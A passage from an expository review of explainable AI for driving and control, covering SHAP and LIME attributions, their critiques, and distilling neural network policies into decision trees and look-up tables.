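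*Missingness* requires a feature that is absent from the input to have an attribution of 0. For example, a single reference input, an empty road with P, G and S all 0, can replace the background data set. S then has the same value in the reference as in the case, so it can't explain any difference between the model's outputs for the two, and its attribution must be 0.

*Consistency* requires that if a feature adds at least as much to the output in a new model as in the old one, no matter which other features are known, its attribution must not fall. For example, if an engineer changes the policy to brake for any short gap, so that f = P OR G, the attribution of G rises from 0.042 to 0.125 with the first background.

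The proof establishes how to divide the credit but not which v to use. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress that the choice of v is often the most consequential one.

### KernelSHAP is LIME with different weights

The exact calculation needs v for all 2^M coalitions. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, estimates the Shapley values from a sample of them. It fits a weighted sum to the coalition values, just as LIME fits one to its samples, but drops the complexity penalty and gives a coalition with k known features the weight

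(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so the fit has to match the base value and the actual output exactly. With three features, the other six coalitions all have weight 1/3, and the regression returns the same +0.417, +0.042 and −0.083 as averaging over orders.

The weights differ more as the number of features grows. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine known features has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Small and large coalitions get more weight because they show a feature's effect most directly, either nearly alone or with nearly all the other features known. LIME's kernel gives more weight to samples close to the original case, whereas KernelSHAP's also gives more weight to samples with almost every feature unknown.

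### What should replace an unknown feature?

Using either background above assumes that the features are independent, which they are not on a real road. SHAP can treat unknown features in two ways.

The interventional treatment keeps the known features fixed and fills in the others from the background data, even when the combination makes no sense. The conditional treatment uses only background inputs that match the known features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values conditionally but then assume independence to make the calculation practical. According to Sarpong and Commey, KernelSHAP is interventional by default.

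The earlier decision-tree example shows the difference. In its 100 moments on a shopping street, short gaps and pedestrians tended to occur together. The car braked in 34 of those moments, so the base value is 0.34 under either treatment.

Suppose only the short gap is known. The interventional treatment sets G to 1 in all 100 moments, and the policy then brakes in 54 of them. The conditional treatment uses only the 36 moments when the gap really was short, and the car braked in 32 of those, or 89%. Knowing that the gap is short is much more informative in the second calculation because it suggests that a pedestrian is there.

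This changes the final attributions. The interventional ones are +0.687 for P, +0.067 for G and −0.093 for S, while the conditional ones are +0.427, +0.271 and −0.038. The gap's attribution is about four times as large under the conditional treatment, although the policy ignores the gap whenever a pedestrian is in the path. The conditional treatment can assign a nonzero value to a feature the model never uses, if that feature is correlated with one it does use.

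Researchers disagree about which treatment is better. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional one for almost all uses, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional one for risk management, because the interventional one tests the model on inputs that never occur. For example, it might give a planner a speed of zero and a braking distance of 60 metres, and the planner's output would reveal little about how it drives.

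The interventional treatment seems better for an engineer looking for a fault in a planner, who needs to know what the planner responds to. The conditional treatment is suited to finding which observations would have let someone predict the braking.

### TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for tree ensembles, which are models that combine the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds. It passes through each tree and tracks how all the coalitions would divide at every test, so it doesn't have to evaluate them one by one.

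Sarpong and Commey describe two modes of TreeSHAP. The interventional mode uses background data as described above. The path-dependent mode needs no separate background data. When the tree tests an unknown feature, this mode follows both branches and weights each by the number of training examples that took it.

The second, path-dependent mode is convenient, but its result depends on the tree's structure. CART's five-leaf braking tree and the four-leaf tree make the same decisions but start with different tests, so with the shopping-street counts, this mode gives different attributions for the same case.

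| SHAP on the shopping-street data | P | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | +0.687 | +0.067 | −0.093 |
| Conditional, either tree | +0.427 | +0.271 | −0.038 |
| Path-dependent, four-leaf tree | +0.643 | +0.155 | −0.138 |
| Path-dependent, five-leaf tree | +0.517 | +0.239 | −0.096 |

All these LIME and SHAP calculations used the same policy, f = P OR (G AND S), and the same case, P=1, G=1, S=0. Only the settings changed, yet the number for the pedestrian ranged from 0.417 to 1. Each result is a correct answer to a slightly different question. But a manufacturer and an insurer who chose different backgrounds for the same accident could honestly disagree about how much the short gap mattered. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions to report with any attribution.

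### What the numbers assume, and where they help

Both methods assume that a sum of separate contributions is a useful summary. In the braking policy, a short gap matters only if the car is closing it fast. The values +0.417, +0.042 and −0.083 don't show that condition, and no other set of three numbers could. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits its samples and showing users the result. In the very wide neighbourhood, for example, LIME's surrogate accounts for 73% of the variation in the braking policy's output.

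LIME also assumes that the chosen parts can express what the model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding patches can't reveal this, because the tone is in every patch. For tables, LIME's default sampling varies each feature independently, even if two of them always move together in the data.

Another assumption is that switching off part of an input removes its information. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) tested this on a photograph that a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they hid every patch except one and filled the hidden patches with their average colour, the network still gave "Eskimo dog" 77%, probably because outlines remained visible. When they used black instead, the probability fell to 9% and "Siberian husky" came first. The choice of colour also swapped the two most important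 patches in LIME's explanation. Background data play the same role in SHAP as the fill colour.

A developer can use LIME and KernelSHAP without retraining a driving network, replacing it with a simpler one or seeing its parameters. The methods need only a numerical output, such as the probability of braking. If a planner chooses among several actions, they can explain each action's score separately. The same procedure works for a neural network, a tree ensemble or hand-written code, so a team can compare very different planners in the same terms.

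They also behave sensibly on some simple models. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's default method for tables, given enough samples and no penalty on large weights, gives no weight to features the model doesn't use. If the model is a weighted sum, each of LIME's weights is proportional to the model's corresponding weight.

Explanations of this kind can expose faults that accuracy figures don't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of test messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The same check could reveal that a driving network brakes for crossing stripes instead of pedestrians.

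### Putting a tree inside LIME

LIME's objective allows surrogates other than a weighted sum. Ribeiro and colleagues listed decision trees and rule lists as alternatives, with tree depth as a possible measure of complexity. A tree can represent conditions that a weighted sum cannot. A tree with four leaves reproduces the braking policy on all eight inputs, whereas LIME's weighted sum for the very wide neighbourhood outputs 0.5 when the car is closing a short gap fast and no pedestrian is in the path.

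Sokol and Flach built LIMEtree on this idea. It samples, queries and weights as LIME does, then fits a single tree that predicts the probabilities of several classes at once. The tree grows one level at a time until it matches the network closely enough or reaches a depth limit. Finally, LIMEtree replaces the value in each leaf with the network's output for the least altered image that reaches that leaf.

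A tree can provide information that a list of weights can't. In one demonstration, the network labelled a picture of a dog with a ball "tennis ball", with a probability of 99.56%. Hiding the ball changed the label to "golden retriever", at 98%. The tree also showed how to get "golden retriever" with the ball still visible. Hiding two other patches gave that label a probability of 91%.

If the tree has a leaf for every combination of parts, it matches the network on every altered version of the input. That takes up to 256 leaves for an image with eight patches. It would take more than 33 million for the 25 named numbers in the highway simulator described earlier, even with each number reduced to a yes-or-no feature. The match is also not guaranteed for ordinary numerical inputs, because a bin such as "gap between 10 and 20 metres" covers many distances. The tree may match the planner at 12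 metres but not at 18.

Other variants produce rules, including LORE and Anchors, which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) list in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. LORE fits a local decision tree and uses it to state the rule behind a decision and the changes that would reverse it. Anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors, searches for a short if-then rule that holds for nearly all altered versions of the input. For the braking case, a suitable rule would be "if a pedestrian is in the path, brake". This resembles the sufficient reasons that Izza and colleagues extract from a tree's path, but Anchors tests its rule on samples, so it can't guarantee it.

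These methods combine the two approaches to explanation, but the network still does the driving.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos propose a variant of LIME called NDT-LIME. It fits an ordinary decision tree to the samples and converts it into a small neural network with the same tests. Training then softens the tests, so that an input close to a threshold follows both branches to some extent. On several benchmark data sets, NDT-LIME matched the original models more closely than LIME's usual surrogates did, but it required more computation. The softening also makes the explanation harder to read, because the output can blend several leaves, and the path to any one leaf then gives only part of the reason for the output.

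## Can a LIME or SHAP explanation be trusted to match the model?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of an opaque model must be wrong. If an explanation matched the model on every input, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. This is a good argument against surrogates that imitate a whole model, but LIME and SHAP explain one output at a time. Their numbers can be correct for that output and still mislead people who read too much into them.

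### Must a simpler account be wrong?

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that should replicate most of the opaque model's behaviour. Because every mismatch between the two is an error, a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time gives wrong explanations 10% of the time. Someone who can't tell which explanations are wrong has reason to doubt all of them.

But an explanation can be much simpler than the model without being false. Under the earlier policy, the car brakes for a pedestrian in the path or for a short gap that is closing fast. The explanation "The car brakes for the pedestrian, whatever the gap and closing speed" is true of this policy, even though it leaves out what the car does on a clear road. Likewise, a local surrogate has to match the model only near one case, and an engineer can check this by comparing the two outputs there.

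Rudin also makes an objection that is harder to answer, which is that an explanation can match a model's outputs without showing how the model produced them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But COMPAS appears to be non-linear, and race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may not depend on race except through those correlations. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

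LIME and SHAP can do better than ProPublica's method if they have access to the model, because they change its inputs and record how its outputs respond. For example, an image altered to show a pedestrian but no crossing stripes can help show whether a network brakes for the pedestrian or the stripes. This works only if the altered inputs separate the two features.

Rudin also objects that an explanation can be correct but leave out too much. Heat maps of one photograph looked essentially the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". They showed which part of the image the network used, but not how it used that part. Similarly, a heat map centred on a pedestrian might accompany a decision to brake or to accelerate. Rudin criticises researchers for showing only the map for the correct label. For a planner, developers could at least show the explanations for the chosen and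 rejected actions side by side.

### What LIME recovers, and what it can miss

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, tested LIME on models simple enough that the correct explanation is known. They analysed a simplified version that samples inputs from a normal distribution, weights them by straight-line distance from the case and does not penalise large weights. For linear models, they found that each of LIME's weights is proportional to the model's own, the same reassuring result as for the default software.

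However, the proportion differs between features. In one experiment, the model had ten features but used only two, adding ten times the first and subtracting ten times the second. Both features matter equally, but with a kernel width of 1, LIME gave them weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second weight fell to zero, so the explanation left out a relevant feature.

This happens because LIME compares samples in the same bin as the case with samples outside that bin. At the width that causes the problem, the feature's weighted average is the same inside and outside the bin, so a linear model's average output is also the same. LIME then finds no effect, however many samples it uses.

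LIME's default software measures distance by counting how many feature values have moved out of their original bins. For this version, Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the kernel width does not affect the weights LIME assigns when explaining a linear model. The number of bins can still cause LIME to miss a feature the model uses.

Suppose a planner raises its target speed by 0.1 metres per second for each extra metre of gap, and the gaps in the data are spread evenly from 0 to 100 metres. The case to explain has a gap of 55 metres. With LIME's default of four bins, it falls in the bin from 50 to 75, whose middle is 62.5. The middles of the other three bins average 45.8, so LIME's weight for the gap is 0.1 × (62.5 − 45.8) = 1.67. With five bins, the case falls in the bin from 40 to 60, whose middle is 50. That is also the average of the other four middles, so the weight is zero. An engineer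 who saw only the second explanation would think the planner ignored the gap.

For non-linear models, the width matters again. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a model trained on wine data and found that one feature's weight changed sign as the width grew. They recommend large widths, where the weights become stable, and consider the default satisfactory.

Averaging over such a large region can produce odd results for decision trees. Consider a tree that brakes only if the gap is short and the closing speed is high. If the gap is short but the closing speed is very low, no small change in either quantity makes the car brake. LIME can still give the short gap a positive weight, because some of its samples combine a short gap with a high closing speed. Garreau and von Luxburg regard this as a flaw, though they expect it to be less visible when a model has many features. The weight reasonably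 describes the whole region but misrepresents the effect of a small change.

*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) similarly found that LIME's explanations of image models make sense for linear models and elementary shape detectors. For smooth models, the weight LIME gives a patch resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. Integrated gradients is another attribution method, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a reference image to the actual one.

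### Does LIME give the same answer twice?

LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same case can produce different explanations. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, measured this using artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions using the first three features. A different set of three features determined the label within each region.

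The researchers trained a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on these data. They then ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region and recorded the top three features each time. The top three varied between runs. LIME also tended to pick the three features that divided the data into regions, and in several regions it mostly missed the features that mattered locally.

Part of the mismatch could come from the forest, since the researchers knew the rule behind the data but not exactly what the forest had learned. In at least one region, LIME's settings seem to have caused the mismatch, because LIME found the three local features there once the researchers drew samples ten times closer to the point.

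Variation between runs is the easier problem to fix. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's weights settle on fixed values as the number of samples grows, so a developer can add samples until repeated runs agree. Very narrow kernels need far more samples. More samples won't remove the jump that can occur when two almost identical cases fall on opposite sides of a bin boundary.

Stable explanations are not necessarily faithful, though. Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to mimic COMPAS, because they had no access to COMPAS itself. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. They considered these explanations trustworthy and thought it probable that COMPAS also used demographic features. Rudin's objection applies to that inference about COMPAS, because LIME explained only the imitation, and an imitation can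 use race to reproduce scores that the original calculated from other factors.

### What a SHAP value cannot tell you about nearby inputs

People often want to know what would happen if a feature changed, such as whether a longer gap would have made the car brake less, or whether the planner responds to the gap at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP values cannot reliably answer such questions for models as flexible as neural networks.

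In a small example, three planners choose a braking strength between 0 and 1 using only the gap to the vehicle ahead. The current gap is 20 metres, and the gaps in the background data are spread evenly from 0 to 40 metres. Because the gap is the only feature, its SHAP value is the planner's output minus its average output over the background data.

| Planner | Braking at 20 m | Average braking | SHAP value of the gap | Effect of one more metre |
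|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always brakes at half strength | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| B: eases off steadily, from 1 at 0 m to 0 at 40 m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.025 |
| C: same as B from 15 to 25 m, no braking elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.125 | +0.375 | −0.025 |

A and B have the same SHAP value, but only B responds to the gap. B and C behave identically around 20 metres, but their SHAP values differ. C's value is positive even though C brakes less when the gap is longer. All these values are correct, because SHAP compares the output with an average that depends on how the planner behaves far from 20 metres.

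The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete method has the local accuracy described earlier, with the average output over the background as its base value. A linear method treats each feature separately if the model is a sum of one-feature functions. Integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP meet both conditions.

The theorem also assumes that the background includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

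Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours near the case, such as braking rising or falling with the gap. According to the theorem, their worst-case chance of being right when the first behaviour is true and their worst-case chance when the second is true add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves with 0.5 for each.

A positive attribution therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero attribution doesn't guarantee that the output is insensitive to the feature, although both inferences are common.

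This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how well SHAP does on the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that it often does poorly. They prove that, under a mild condition on the background, the sign of any complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time for one very simple family of functions, axⁿ − x with a random a.

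They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, with ten trained networks for each. For 20 inputs per data set, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the network's output. They checked whether the attributions could predict the direction of the effect, and whether they could predict if the network was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and two methods based on the network's slope sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

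LIME's advantage may not hold in its default software. Bilodeau and colleagues drew LIME's samples from near each input, whereas the default version for tabular data samples across each feature's whole range.

Sampling the unknown features conditionally does not solve this problem for SHAP. If features are correlated, conditional sampling breaks the linearity condition, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. But with one feature, or with independent features, it gives the same values as the usual interventional approach, so it couldn't distinguish planner A from planner B either.

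Changing the background can help. If the only reference input is the same scene with a gap of 21 metres, the SHAP value is the difference between the planner's outputs at 20 and 21 metres. That difference is 0 for A and +0.025 for B and C, which is what the engineer wanted to know.

At that point SHAP adds nothing to querying the planner directly, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They calculate how many queries it takes to detect whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%, assuming the output never changes faster than the inputs. For ten features changing together, about 20,000 queries give a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms. By the same formula, a single feature needs five queries. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so direct querying works best for narrow questions, such as the effect of a longer gap.

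### Can an irrelevant feature get the most credit?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above all the relevant ones. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the output but would no longer do so if any value were removed.

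The braking policy contains a mild case of this problem. When a pedestrian is in the path, the gap is short and the vehicle is not closing fast, the pedestrian alone guarantees braking. The gap and the closing speed are irrelevant in this sense, yet their Shapley values were +0.042 and −0.083. Huang and Marques-Silva's first example is the same function and case with the zeros and ones swapped.

Their most striking example has four features and could, in driving terms, be an alarm for a faulty sensor. The alarm sounds if monitoring is on and exactly two of three sensors report an obstacle. If monitoring is on and all three sensors report one, the alarm stays silent. The sensors' agreement is enough to keep it silent, whether monitoring is on or off. Monitoring is therefore irrelevant here, but it gets the largest Shapley value.

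A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of zero. Suppose a switch selects either the camera or the radar, and the car brakes if the selected sensor detects an obstacle. Both sensors detect one, and the switch is set to radar. The switch is relevant because "radar selected, and radar detects an obstacle" is a minimal sufficient reason to brake, but its Shapley value is zero.

| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value | Score based on sufficiency |
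|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm: each of the three sensors | yes | −0.12 | 0.33 |
| Alarm: monitoring on | no | +0.17 | 0 |
| Switch: camera detects obstacle | yes | +0.125 | 0.17 |
| Switch: radar detects obstacle | yes | +0.375 | 0.67 |
| Switch: set to radar | yes | 0 | 0.17 |

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already reported such cases, found by searching through all functions of up to four yes-or-no features. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that they also exist for larger numbers of features. With five features, they show that a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero in at least 14 of about 4.3 billion functions. They call their bounds fairly loose, so the true number may be much higher.

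Defenders of SHAP can reply that a Shapley value measures how far a feature moved the expected output from its average, whereas a sufficient reason identifies what guarantees the output. Turning monitoring on does make an alarm more likely, so +0.17 is a sensible measure of its effect on the expected output. The plus sign means that the feature pushed towards an alarm, although none sounded. Huang and Marques-Silva object that people widely take Shapley values to measure a feature's influence on the prediction, and that irrelevant features are never needed to keep or change a prediction.

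The examples show that a SHAP ranking can't be read as a list of reasons, although they don't reveal any mistake in the Shapley calculation. An investigator who took the switch's SHAP value of zero as proof that it played no part would miss why the car relied on its radar.

Conditional sampling makes no difference here, because the features in these examples are independent. It does help to change the quantity that SHAP divides among the features. Huang and Marques-Silva mention proposals to combine Shapley values with sufficient reasons. One way to do this is to set v(A), the value of knowing the features in A, to 1 if those features guarantee the output and to 0 if they don't. An irrelevant feature then always scores zero, because adding it never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Every relevant feature gets a positive score, as the last column of the table shows.

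The corrected score no longer shows whether a feature pushed towards the output or away from it. It also requires proof that a set of features is sufficient for all possible inputs, which sampling can't provide. Sufficiency is easy to check for a decision tree but can be very hard to check for a large neural network.

### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use LIME, SHAP and similar methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They mostly compared the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable.

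The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on two tabular data sets, a news text data set and an image data set. On COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news text, for most pairs, fewer than 10% of each method's top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations.

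LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images, sharing 95% of their top patches on average and giving 85% the same rank. This may be only because both methods hide the same patches and fit a weighted sum to the results. If hiding a patch doesn't remove its information, both can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is faithful to the model.

In a separate study by Krishna and colleagues, about two dozen researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. In 68% of their answers, they judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Of the responses about how to resolve disagreements, 86% were either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing what to do.

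Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. For planner C, a method that measures the slope gives the gap −0.025 and SHAP gives it +0.375, and both are correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because each depends on its own assumptions. With their reporting checklist, readers would at least know which assumptions a developer made, but they still couldn't conclude from a zero that the planner ignores a feature. Users would also still face the practical problem that Krishna and colleagues found, because they have to decide what they want to know before they can choose a method.

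*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods give similar results, with developers controlling how much the explanations disagree. This could spare users some confusing results. But it changes the model to make the explanations consistent, and consistent explanations can still share an error. Someone can also deliberately build a model for which both LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations.

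## Does a tree drive or fly as well as the neural network it replaces?

On many control tasks with a few named inputs, such as keeping a simulated car in its lane, a small tree scores about as well as a neural network. On harder tasks, such as making a simulated robot run, trees have usually scored well below the network or needed thousands of nodes (tests and leaves), far more than a person can understand.

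### Rudin's case that readable models need not be less accurate

Rudin disputes the common assumption that a model must give up accuracy to become readable. Many different models usually predict almost equally well on a finite data set. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably contains at least one model that people can read. The argument doesn't guarantee that such a model exists, and if one does, somebody still has to find it.

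*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It also objects that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable alternative.

Most of the evidence for this view comes from tables of records with meaningful columns, such as age and number of previous arrests. The three-rule list that predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS is typical. Control is different because each action affects what the system observes next. A car that steers slightly wrong drifts into positions that its training data may not cover, where it is likely to make more mistakes. A single wrong action can also do more damage than a thousand minor ones.

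But control can also tolerate more variation. A car that brakes half a second earlier or later may still stop safely, so many different policies can achieve the same result, which makes the Rashomon set larger. Only experiments can show whether that set contains a readable policy for a given task.

### Copying the network with VIPER

The simplest way to get a tree policy is to record a network's decisions and fit a tree to them. But the recordings cover only the situations the network gets into. If the network always stays in the middle of the lane, the tree never learns to return from the edge. An older method called DAGGER solves this by letting the tree drive and recording what the network would have done in each situation.

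Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on DAGGER because they wanted policies that a computer could check for safety. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. The network drives in the first round, and the latest tree drives after that.
2. Label every state with the action the network would take there.
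3. Add these examples to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the pool, picking a state more often if a wrong action there would be more costly.
5. Fit a tree to this set with CART.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. The weight of a state s in step 4 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards. V(s) is the reward to expect from following the network throughout, and the minimum is over all possible actions. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst available action.

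Suppose a car records 1,000 moments, ten of them with a pedestrian in its path, and the network brakes only in those ten. The penalty is 1 point for braking for no reason and 90 for failing to brake for a pedestrian. One small tree never brakes, so it disagrees with the network in ten moments. A second tree brakes for every pedestrian but also for 50 harmless shadows. Under unweighted imitation, the first tree ranks higher because its output fidelity is 99% and the second tree's is 95%. With VIPER's weights, the first tree's errors total 10 × 90 = 900 and the second's total 50 × 1 = 50, so the second tree ranks higher.

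Bastani and colleagues construct an even more extreme case. A network moves an agent left along a row of positions, then down at the right moment to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the network in only one position but collects nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere yet collects a reward nearly as large at the other end. Output fidelity can therefore be a very poor guide to performance.

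They also prove that, with this weighting, the reward lost to imitation errors grows in proportion to the length of the task, provided the copy is accurate in the states where mistakes lose a lot of reward. Under the corresponding guarantee for DAGGER, the loss can grow with the square of the length. The proof doesn't cover CART, so VIPER has no such guarantee.

For the video game Pong, the tree's inputs were quantities such as the ball's position and velocity instead of the image. VIPER's tree matched the network's perfect score of 21 with 769 nodes, while unweighted imitation needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed only 127 nodes and unweighted imitation needed 3,459, so going from 20 to 21 made VIPER's tree about six times larger.

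Tree size varied enormously between tasks. The tree for balancing a pole on a moving cart had three nodes, a single test with two leaves. The tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189.

### Does the weighting really make trees smaller?

Kohler and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit on Pong, where weighted and unweighted trees with the same number of nodes performed about equally well. They suggest three possible reasons: their trees can test the difference between two features, they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth, and some of their networks did not provide good estimates of each action's value. The argument for weighting still makes sense when a few decisions matter far more than the rest, but the tenfold reduction in size may be specific to the original set-up.

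Kohler and colleagues' trees were also much smaller. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games. One reason may be the difference tests, which let a tree work out an object's velocity by comparing its current and previous positions. Bastani and colleagues had supplied the velocities directly. Kohler and colleagues' trees failed, however, on two simulated legged robots, Walker2d and Hopper.

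Replacing networks with trees is harder for teams of robots. A tree trained separately learns to cooperate with the other agents' networks, but the simplified trees that replace those networks may act differently. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which extends VIPER to several agents, therefore grows all the trees together and predicts what the other trees will do. In three simulated environments, with trees no more than six tests deep, the resulting teams coordinated better than teams of separately trained trees.

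### Training the tree for the task itself

A small tree can't copy everything a network does, so it matters which parts it copies. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, give an example from Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. VIPER's tree, which imitated an expert policy, used some of its leaves for the right-hand side of the grid, where the expert often went but the tree never did. That left too few leaves to avoid the holes on the left.

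Their own method, OMDT, finds a tree without imitating an expert. It describes the task and the tree in one set of linear equations and inequalities, whose unknowns include each test in the tree, the action in each leaf and how often the agent takes each action in each state. A standard solver then searches for the tree with the highest expected reward and, given enough time, proves that no tree of that size does better.

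Vos and Verwer tested decision trees with at most eight leaves on 13 small problems. They scaled the scores so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best possible policy of any size. The tree scored close to 1 on eight of the problems, including one where an operator decides when to switch the traffic lights at a junction. On the largest Frozen Lake grid, their method, OMDT, scored 0.68 and VIPER scored 0.19. On noughts and crosses, VIPER scored 0.80 and OMDT 0.43, because OMDT's solver had not finished within its two-hour limit.

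These results support Rudin's argument for small control problems, but OMDT is hard to extend to a car because it needs a complete list of states and the probability of every transition between them. The largest of the 13 problems had 2,424 states, while a planner that receives continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many. Vos and Verwer later developed DTPO, which showed that tree policies can match neural networks, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026).

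### Trees on driving tasks

Steering and acceleration are continuous, but an ordinary tree can output only as many different values as it has leaves. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) instead puts a short formula in each leaf. The tree's tests determine which leaf applies, and that leaf's formula calculates the steering angle or acceleration from a few inputs.

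They train this tree by reinforcement learning, without a network to copy. Ordinary trees are hard to train this way because a tiny change in a threshold usually changes nothing, which gives the training algorithm no indication of which direction is better. In their method, each node has a weight for every input. When the tree acts, the node uses only the input with the largest weight and gives a strict yes or no. When the algorithm calculates its adjustments, it treats both the choice of input and the yes-or-no answer as gradual.

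The tree that drives is therefore the same tree that the algorithm trains. An earlier approach trained a tree with gradual tests and made them strict only at the end. On a lane-keeping task, this step reduced the score from 465 to −43,526.

Paleja and colleagues compared their 16-leaf trees with neural networks of three sizes on four simulated driving tasks. In lane keeping, the policy steers along a curving lane. In the other three, it controls one vehicle to keep traffic flowing smoothly around a single-lane ring, a multi-lane ring or a figure of eight.

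For lane keeping, a tree whose formulas used two inputs scored 458.5, compared with 478.2 for the best network, which had about 69,000 parameters. On the multi-lane ring, the best tree scored 1,280.8, about 3% more than the best network's 1,239.5. The paper's figure of a 33% improvement compares the tree with the average of the three networks, one of which did very badly.

Ordinary trees with a fixed action in each leaf also did surprisingly well. Trained to imitate the largest network, they had the highest average scores on the single-lane ring and the figure of eight, though only by about 1%. They were less consistent at lane keeping, where a tree with 256 leaves scored −359 after learning from the network's recordings and one with 16 leaves scored 395 after DAGGER training. How the tree learns and whether its output can vary smoothly apparently matter a good deal for steering.

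These are narrow tasks with named inputs and no pedestrians. Paleja and colleagues also ran a tree policy on physical robots in a scenario with 14 small cars, but none of the experiments in this section used a tree to drive a full-size vehicle on a road.

### From a network to a gear-shift table

Engineers already control many parts of a car with look-up tables, which they can read and edit by hand. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) used a tree to turn a neural network into such a table. The network selected the gear of a simulated automatic transmission based on vehicle speed, engine speed and accelerator position.

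They recorded the network's choice at 100 values of each input, a million combinations in all, and fitted trees of different depths. To turn a tree into a table, they divided each input's range at the tree's thresholds for that input. The tree they examined most closely had three levels of tests, with two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, so its table has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries.

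On a standard US driving cycle, the table achieved 40.88 miles per gallon, compared with 46.50 for the network and 38.76 for the existing controller. The table lost most of the network's fuel savings but still beat the existing controller. It also stayed within the test's speed tolerance throughout, while the other two each went outside it eight times. Laflamme and colleagues chose this tree because it was the smallest to beat the existing controller on this cycle, so the result is a favourable example. On other driving cycles, trees of this depth generally used more fuel than the networks, and their results varied more.

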